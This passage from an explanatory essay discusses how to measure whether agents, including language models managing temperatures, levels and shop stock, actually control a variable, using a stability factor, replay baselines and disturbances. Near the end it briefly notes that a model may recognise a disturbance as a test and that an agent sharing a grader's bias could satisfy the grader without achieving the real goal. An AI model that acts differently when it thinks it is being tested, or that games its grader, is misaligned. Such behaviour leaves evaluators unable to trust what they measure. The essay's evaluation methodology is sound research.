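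*Mind Readings*, a collection of Marken's papers, includes a 1989 article he wrote with Powers that models the use of random actions as a control process. The model keeps the favourable consequences of these actions and rejects the unfavourable ones. The article reports that people can navigate in the same way. In a 1985 experiment by Marken, subjects kept a moving cursor near a target by pressing a bar, although every press sent the cursor off in a random direction.

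Powers (2003), in *E-coli reorganization principle*, describes a program in which a dot moves across the screen at constant speed and the user has to get it into a circle. Each tap of the space bar gives the dot a random new direction. Powers says that people manage this at least half as fast as if they could steer, though he gives no data. The figure is plausible. Suppose a user taps whenever the dot stops getting closer, and keeps tapping until it is getting closer again. If taps take no time and the target is a point, the dot travels on average 1.75 times the straight-line distance, an efficiency of 57%. A user who taps until the dot is heading almost straight at the target would do better, and slow reactions would lower the efficiency.

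Marken's online version, *Selection of Consequences* (2014), reports this efficiency, the straight distance divided by the distance travelled, after each run. It is a weak measure of control, because a dot that started out in the right direction by luck would score 100% without a single tap. The page also offers two simulated players. One taps to select movement towards the target, and reaches it. In the other, movement towards the target makes tapping more probable, and the dot wanders. Marken takes this as evidence that consequences don't select responses, but it is evidence only against a learner that strengthens tapping in general. A learner that strengthened tapping *while the dot is moving away* would arrive at the successful strategy, and any reinforcement-learning agent that observes the direction of movement could do this.

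We can test which measures detect this kind of control by putting a swimmer on the line. It moves one unit per step in its current direction and faces the same disturbance as the agent. It keeps its direction while heading towards zero, but when it is heading away or is at zero, it chooses its next direction at random, with equal odds. The table compares it with the original agent and the on–off switch after 100 steps.

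| Measure | Original agent | On–off switch | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of position | 2.4 | 0.7 | 5.1 |
| Slope of action on position | −0.25 | −0.86 | −0.12 |
| Disturbance with next action | −0.11 | −0.34 | −0.09 |
| Summed disturbance with summed actions | −0.94 | −0.98 | −0.89 |
| *S*, replay baseline | −3.1 | −6.6 | −1.9 |

The swimmer controls its position less well than the other two do, but its control is easy to detect from both the summed correlation and the stability factor. The variance would be 20 without any agent, so the swimmer makes the position much steadier.

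A tester who records only the directions the swimmer draws will find no sign of control, because each draw is a fair coin toss and has zero correlation with the position, the disturbance and everything else before it. The control lies entirely in when the swimmer draws, which is at every step while it is moving away and never while it is approaching. Comparing its turning rates in the two conditions shows this. Cheng (2025), in an article on navigation by organisms from microbes to ants, urges researchers to pay much more attention to the intervals between events. In the swimmer's case, nothing else about the individual actions would reveal the control. Cheng also points out that fluctuations can look random without being truly random. For a computer program, the tester can check this because the random draws are on record.

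The slope of −0.12 is real but easy to misread, because the swimmer responds only to whether it is approaching, not to how far away it is. An agent whose average move was −0.12*x* would have about the same slope and variance. To tell them apart, the tester must split the records by the direction of the previous move. At a distance of 3, the swimmer always carries on if it is approaching and turns half the time if it is moving away, whereas the other agent's probabilities depend only on distance.

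The rule for turning also sets how fast such a system makes progress. If it swims along a line at constant speed and chooses each new direction by a coin toss, its average speed towards the source is

(*T*₁ − *T*₂) / (*T*₁ + *T*₂)

times its swimming speed, where *T*₁ is the average length of a run towards the source and *T*₂ that of a run away from it. Runs that are three times as long in the right direction give half the full speed. A model in *Feedback Between Motion and Sensation Provides Nonlinear Boost in Run-and-tumble Navigation* (2016) reaches nearly that speed. It includes a positive feedback, in which a run up the gradient makes a tumble less likely and so prolongs itself. Real cells seem to get less out of what they sense. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026) describes work in which they lost most of the information in the chemical signal while processing it, and turned only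 a fraction into progress.

While a bacterium is travelling to a source, the stability factor of its position would be misleading, because the position is supposed to change. A better candidate for the controlled variable is the rate at which the concentration rises or falls, which is what the cell senses. Position becomes a sensible candidate once the cell has arrived and stays near the source while the liquid carries it about, as in the example of the swimmer on the line.

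## What has been measured in trained agents, and how would a full test run?

No published study seems to have calculated a stability factor for a trained agent, or taken one through the whole test for the controlled variable. Roachford (2023), in *Ensoul*, proposed applying the test to artificial systems but reported no experiment. Other researchers have carried out some of the steps for other purposes. They have pushed simulated robots until the robots fell over, and had language models hold a temperature or a stock level. One pair of researchers has published logs from which anyone could calculate *S*.

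### Rewards and falls

Researchers usually judge reinforcement learning agents by their reward, which can be high even if the agents make little use of feedback. Many researchers tested such agents on Atari games, which originally responded to the same button presses in the same way every time, so an agent could do well by memorising a sequence. The usual remedy, "sticky actions", repeats the agent's previous action in place of its new one a quarter of the time. In simulated running, researchers later got respectable scores from simple oscillators whose commands did not depend on how the robot was moving.

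Sticky actions stop agents from relying on memorised sequences, but they make a poor disturbance for calculating *S* because they depend on the agent's own choices. The disturbance is the difference between the agent's previous action and the one it has just chosen, so an agent that keeps pressing the same button isn't disturbed at all. A random push that doesn't depend on the agent's actions avoids this problem.

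Gulrez and Mansell (2021), in *High Performance Across Two Atari Paddle Games*, built a player by hand instead of training it. Its top level keeps the distance between paddle and ball at zero, and three lower levels turn the error into button presses. Its best score in Breakout was 862, compared with 2 for a random player and 864 for the human record they cite. Its best score in Pong was 18 out of 21. Gulrez and Mansell did not disturb the paddle, so these scores also don't measure how strongly the player controls the distance. But the player would be useful for checking a test procedure, because the tester knows in advance which variable it controls.

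Agents with similar rewards can respond very differently to disturbances. *Configuration Path Control* (2022) trained ten neural networks to walk in simulation, all with similar rewards. It then added noise to the joint torques or struck the walkers, and averaged the time to fall over 100 trials. The times varied widely between networks. Walkers run by controllers based on the same networks' recorded movements stayed up about four times as long under torque noise and twice as long under blows. Time to fall measures how robust a walker is, but not whether it controls its height, speed or body angle.

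Vector Institute's *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* describes a similar set-up, in which outside forces act on a cart that balances a pole. Since the tester sets the force, adding a replay baseline would take little extra work.

### Language models that hold a temperature

A large language model, a network trained to continue text, becomes an agent when a program describes the situation to it in words at each step and carries out the action in its reply. In Rasheed, Ravik and San's *Large Language Models for Control* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o ran the heater and fan of a small greenhouse with a live plant inside. The prompt gave the current, outside and target temperatures, and the model followed the changing target without further help. Adding past data or a program that predicts the temperature did not reliably reduce the error, and some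 versions with a predictor oscillated near the target.

However, following a target doesn't require much feedback. A greenhouse loses heat roughly in proportion to how much warmer it is than its surroundings, so somebody who knows the target and the outside temperature can estimate the right heater setting without reading the thermometer inside. To show that the model uses the thermometer, the researchers would have to disturb the greenhouse, for example by opening a flap, and see whether the model adjusts the heating.

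*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment with such a disturbance, in which language models had to keep the average temperature of two heaters at a target while a fan cooled one of them. This is a good choice of disturbance because it can distinguish an agent that holds the average, which can let the two temperatures drift apart, from one that holds each heater steady. But the fan ran throughout, so the disturbance didn't vary and couldn't be correlated with the heating. One model proposed the power settings, a second checked whether they would bring the average closer to the target, and a third revised them if they wouldn't, so any control would be a property of the three together.

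How well a model controls a variable also depends on its capability. *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a similar box for about six hours, in one-minute steps. The smaller models often misunderstood what the heater and fan do, while the two most capable, Qwen-3 14B and GPT-4o, tracked the temperature accurately. All five are old by the standards of 2026, so their failures are weak evidence about current models.

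Engineers rarely put a language model directly in a fast control loop. According to the survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), the model usually sits above an ordinary controller and adjusts that controller's targets or settings. The model takes time to reply, so it acts on old readings, which limits the gain it can use.

*OperAItor* (2026) is an example of this arrangement. A simulated chemical plant has eight ordinary control loops, and a language model steps in when something goes wrong. Without the model, 18 fault scenarios shut the plant down, costing $399,000. With one of three small models and checks on its actions, 5 to 8 scenarios shut it down, and the plant recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of the loss. *S* for a temperature in this plant would mostly reflect the ordinary loops. Comparing runs with and without the model isolates the model's contribution, but a count of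 shutdowns doesn't show which variables it steadied.

### One level, then two

The nearest equivalent of a tracking experiment is Pihlakas and Kuriakose's *BioBlue* (2025). A language model has to keep a level near a target. At each step it adds some amount, and the environment then adds a random whole number between −5 and 3:

new level = level + amount added + random change

The model can't remove anything, so if the level is too high it has to wait. It receives a penalty when the level is more than 10 units from the target, and a reward for whatever it adds. Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran two small 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten times each for 100 steps. Both mostly kept the level near its target and handled the random changes well.

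No overall scores were published, but the equation can be used to estimate the score for good control. The random change has a variance of 6.7 per step, so the level would have a variance of about 667 after 100 steps if nobody added anything. A simple rule that always tops the level up to the same mark would hold its standard deviation to about 4, giving an *S* at step 100 of −5.5 with the no-action baseline and about −8 with the replay baseline. The raw logs are public, so it would be easy to calculate how close the two models came.

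A tester would also have to report the average level. The random change averages −1 per step, so without additions the level would fall by about 100 over the run. A blind agent that added 1 unit at every step would prevent this fall, but its *S* would be 0, because adding the same amount in every run doesn't change the variance across runs.

With two independent levels to maintain, both models regularly failed. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both levels for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second although it was already above its target, and by step 100 that level was 227 units too high. In another run, the additions to the second level grew by 5 at a time until they reached 325 per step, and the level ended almost 11,000 units too high. The model's own additions would account for nearly all the variance in such runs, so *S* with the replay baseline would be about 0, the same as for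 an agent that did nothing.

A regression can mislead, as it does for the last nine steps of the run that ended 227 units too high. For the first level, regressing the amount added on the level just before gives a slope of −0.61. The model does seem to have controlled this level throughout, because it added 1, 1, 5 and 6 units when the level was below target and nothing when it was above. To the second level it added 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 3 units, when the right amount was always zero. But that level happened to rise slowly while the amounts were falling, so the slope is −0.27, which looks like moderate control. A tester who measured the level from its known target would see the mistake, because a controller wouldn't add anything to a level more than 200 units too high.

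Nine steps are far too few to estimate a gain, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose printed this run because it went wrong. But the amounts fit one of their suspected explanations for the failures, that the models continue patterns in their own past actions, which the prompt includes. A tester could check this by showing the model the same level with different histories. If the amount it adds changes with the history but hardly at all with the level, the model isn't controlling the level.

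*Large Language Models in the Loop* argues that a stable control loop stays stable with a language model above it if the model's errors are bounded. The system then settles within a range that depends on the size of the errors and the time between calls to the model. The runaway, with additions of up to 325 units, shows that we cannot simply assume the errors are bounded.

### Keeping a shop in stock

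Stock is harder to control because orders take time to arrive. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), language models ordered goods for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Six conditions, including demand, port congestion and the state of a canal, changed at random, and the models saw only indirect signs of them, such as waiting times at the port. A random seed fixed these changes in advance, so every agent with the same seed faced the same ones whatever it ordered. This makes a replay baseline easy to calculate.

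Deb and Krishnan measured cost rather than stability. Their score is

skill = (*C*base − *C*agent) / (*C*base − *C*ref)

where *C*base is the cost of a simple ordering rule and *C*ref that of a program that sees the same signs as the model, works out the probability of each hidden condition and picks the order that looks cheapest. In one case the costs were $9,101 for the simple rule, $6,932 for the reference program and $8,539 for Claude Sonnet 5, which gives a skill of 0.26.

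Each of four models played 50 seeds once and identified 84% to 88% of the disruptions, usually in the week they began. Average skill was 0.62 for GPT-5.4 and 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 5, but −0.13 for Grok 4.5 and −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The last two did worse on average than the simple rule, which ignores all the signs of disruption but does use feedback. Each week the rule orders enough to raise the total stock, on the shelf and on the way, to about 93 units, so it corrects the whole error in that total at once.

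The records show two ways an agent can identify a disturbance and still handle it badly. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised that the port was congested but kept counting the 104 units in transit as usable stock and stopped ordering by sea. It ended with four weeks of empty shelves. In another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro recognised that a canal had closed. Within two weeks it had fixed its freight rates for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 units, although it sold about 20 a week and already had 117 on the way. The costs continued long after the two-week closure ended.

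Deb and Krishnan also found that shelves were empty more often in weeks when a model had identified a problem than in weeks when it had missed one (34% versus 19% for Claude Sonnet 5). This is probably because severe problems are both easier to notice and harder to prevent, so the figures don't show that noticing a problem makes the outcome worse.

Other studies of stock-keeping have found the bullwhip effect, in which orders swing more widely than the customer demand behind them. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), teams of language models show it too, although their orders vary much less than those of human groups. An agent that overreacts like this can have a clearly negative *S* while keeping its stock no steadier than constant orders would. *AIM-Bench* (2025), which covers five stock-keeping tasks with random demand and delivery times, uses costs, stockouts and turnover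 as its main criteria. Adding a stability ratio, with constant orders as the baseline, would show how much of the result is due to steadier stock.

### Testing a gridworld agent

A full test is easiest to run in a simple simulated world. For example, an agent on a grid could be rewarded in training for staying on a marker that is always in the middle. The main candidates for the variable it controls are its position and its distance from the marker. Others might be its distance from a wall or from another object.

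Before testing the agent, the tester should try the procedure on two programs with known answers, such as one written to follow the marker and one that moves at random. If the procedure finds control in the random program or misses it in the one that follows the marker, the records or the baseline contain a mistake.

The next step is to disturb the candidates independently, by pushing the agent and by moving the marker. The table extends the example of the agent on a line, whose average move corrects a quarter of the error. The marker now moves at random as often as the agent is pushed, and the values are for step 100 with the replay baseline.

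| What the agent controls | *S* for its position | *S* for its distance from the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Its position | −3.1 | −0.6 |
| Its distance from the marker | −0.7 | −4.3 |

If the marker never moved, all four values would be −3.1. When it moves, the wrong candidate still has a negative *S* because the two variables overlap, but the ranking is clear.

To get the gain, the tester regresses each action in the same records on the agent's position and the marker's position together. For an agent that follows the marker, the slope is −0.25 on its own position and +0.25 on the marker's. For an agent that holds its position, the slope on the marker's position is 0. As another check, the tester correlates summed actions with summed disturbances across episodes. For the agent that follows the marker, the correlation is −0.96 with the summed disturbance to its distance from the marker and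 −0.68 with the summed pushes alone.

The sensing check hides the marker's real position from the agent. Showing the agent the marker's position from another episode, while the real marker moves independently, is safer than blanking the marker out, because a network that has never seen a grid without a marker may behave strangely for reasons unrelated to control. If the agent relies on seeing the marker, *S* for the distance should then rise to about 0, measured against a replay baseline from the same runs.

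The tester also needs a confidence interval around each value. Steps within an episode depend on one another, so the tester should resample whole episodes, not single steps. With 50 episodes, an *S* of −4.3 has a 95% interval of roughly −3 to −6. With ten episodes, the number Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran per model, the interval is roughly −2 to −9. A gridworld agent needs little enough compute to run for thousands of episodes.

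### Testing an agent that keeps stock

The same procedure works for a language model that runs a shop, but some steps are harder. The obvious candidate for the controlled variable is the number of units on the shelf. Another is the total number of units on the shelf and on the way, which Deb and Krishnan's simple rule controls.

Suppose the shop sells an average of 20 units a week, with a standard deviation of 4, and orders take three weeks to arrive. An agent following the simple rule orders each week exactly what it sold the week before. The values at the end of week 26 are as follows.

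| Candidate | Observed variance | Expected variance, replay | *S* | Slope of orders on the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock on the shelf | 64 | 768 | −2.5 | −0.25 |
| Stock on the shelf and on the way | 16 | 816 | −6.1 | −1 |

The total scores much better because the agent can correct it at once. Sales made while an order is on its way keep changing the shelf stock, and the agent can't do anything about them. Regressing orders on shelf stock alone gives a slope of −0.25, so a tester who did this would underestimate how strongly the agent responds.

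These figures assume that unmet demand counts as negative stock. In *STOCKTAKE*, as in most shops, customers leave when the shelf is empty, and stock never falls below zero. An agent that orders nothing therefore ends every run with an empty shelf, so the variance is zero and the stock looks perfectly controlled. To correct for this, the tester has to record unmet demand and subtract it from the stock.

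Changes in demand affect both candidates, so the tester also needs disturbances that separate them. Cancelling a shipment of ten units reduces the total immediately but doesn't affect the shelf until the shipment would have arrived. An agent that controls the total and knows about the cancellation will replace the ten units in its next order, while an agent that looks only at the shelf will respond weeks later.

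Runs are expensive, and the agent's own randomness can account for much of the variation in the results. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports that agents' orders varied from run to run even when demand was held fixed, and that asking for several orders and averaging them did not produce a stable policy. A tester should therefore run each seed several times. The tester can then use the spread among runs with the same events to estimate how much variation comes from the agent, and compare seeds to see how the agent responds to events. Deb and Krishnan ran each model once per seed, at a sampling temperature of 0. They note that model hosts can introduce some randomness even then, but they did not measure how much.

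Hiding the stock level from a language model isn't simple either, because the prompt usually contains a record of past orders and sales, from which the model can work out the stock. If the tester reports a false number, the model may detect that it doesn't match the record. The tester has to change the whole record consistently or remove it, and removing it changes the agent's task.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) proposes a related test that had not been run. The test would multiply the numbers that an agent built on GPT-5.4 receives from its tools by a random factor, with a standard deviation of 1%, 5% or 10%, and measure how much the agent's behaviour changes. These are errors in what the agent senses, not disturbances to the variable itself, and an agent that controls the variable well would respond to them too. A large change in behaviour could therefore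 mean either that the agent is unstable or that it controls the variable strongly. To find out which, the tester would have to disturb the variable itself.

### Goals reached once, and other hard cases

Many tasks, such as fetching a key or booking a flight, leave the agent nothing to correct once they are done. If every run ends with the agent holding the key, the observed variance is zero, even though the agent may be doing nothing to keep it. The tester can take the key away and see whether the agent goes back for it. But in many environments the episode ends at success, so the tester would have to extend it, and an agent that never lost a key in training might not react. A failure to react shows that the agent doesn't control possession of the key in that situation, but not that getting the key didn't matter to it in training.

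The agent is easier to test while it is still on its way to the key. If the tester blocks the usual path at random places and the agent finds another way round, its actions depend on the obstacle. The replay baseline still works if the tester compares success rates instead of variances. If the agent gets the key in 95% of blocked runs and its replayed actions succeed in 20%, feedback accounts for the difference.

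Episodes that end in failure cause the opposite problem. If a robot's episode stops when it falls, the data for later steps include only the robots still standing, and the variance of their body angle makes control look better than it was. The tester can report the proportion that fell alongside *S*, or compare times to fall, as in *Configuration Path Control*. Pihlakas and Kuriakose avoided the problem by running every episode for 100 steps.

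A language model may also recognise that the tester introduced the disturbance. If 30 units vanish from the stock overnight, it might reorder them, report a theft or conclude that somebody is testing it. Its response depends on how it explains the loss as well as on the loss's size, so no single gain describes it. In response to the canal closure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ordered far more than it had lost, so it was reacting to a prediction. Disturbances that resemble ordinary events, such as a busy week, cause less trouble, but they become conspicuous if the tester makes them very large.

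Some variables, such as whether a customer is satisfied or a report is accurate, are expressed only in words and have to be turned into numbers, often by another language model. Deb and Krishnan used one to decide which problems each model had identified in its weekly notes. A second grader gave exactly the same list of problems in 43% of the weeks they compared, but agreed in 89% of them on which of the real problems the notes mentioned. Agreement between graders therefore depends heavily on how the question is worded.

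Random grading errors also make control look weaker. Suppose the true *S* is −4, so the expected variance is 25 times the observed variance. If the errors have the same variance as the observed variance, adding them to both reduces the ratio from 25 to 13 and changes *S* to −2.6. A bias that the grader shares with the agent would be worse, because the agent could then satisfy the grader without affecting what the tester cares about.

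### From a controlled variable to a goal

A successful test shows that an agent controls a variable under the tested conditions, but the agent may control it only as a means to something else. For example, a shopkeeper keeps stock steady to make money, and would run it down before closing the shop.

Changing the costs attached to a variable can show whether something else sets its reference value. In *STOCKTAKE*, storing a unit costs $1 a week, and being out of stock when a customer wants one costs $20. If storage cost $10 a week, the formula behind the simple rule would lower the target from about 93 units to 83. An agent that adjusts its stock in this way still controls it just as strongly, but around a different reference value. Something else, perhaps total cost, determines that value, so total cost is the next candidate to test.

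The tester also has to find out where the reference value comes from. In *BioBlue* the prompt gives the target, so a model that holds the level at 100 may be doing so only because it was told to. Running the same model with a different target, with a reworded prompt, and with no target would show how much the control depends on the prompt. For the two heaters in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, the tester would also have to remove the model that checks the power settings, since they may drift without it.
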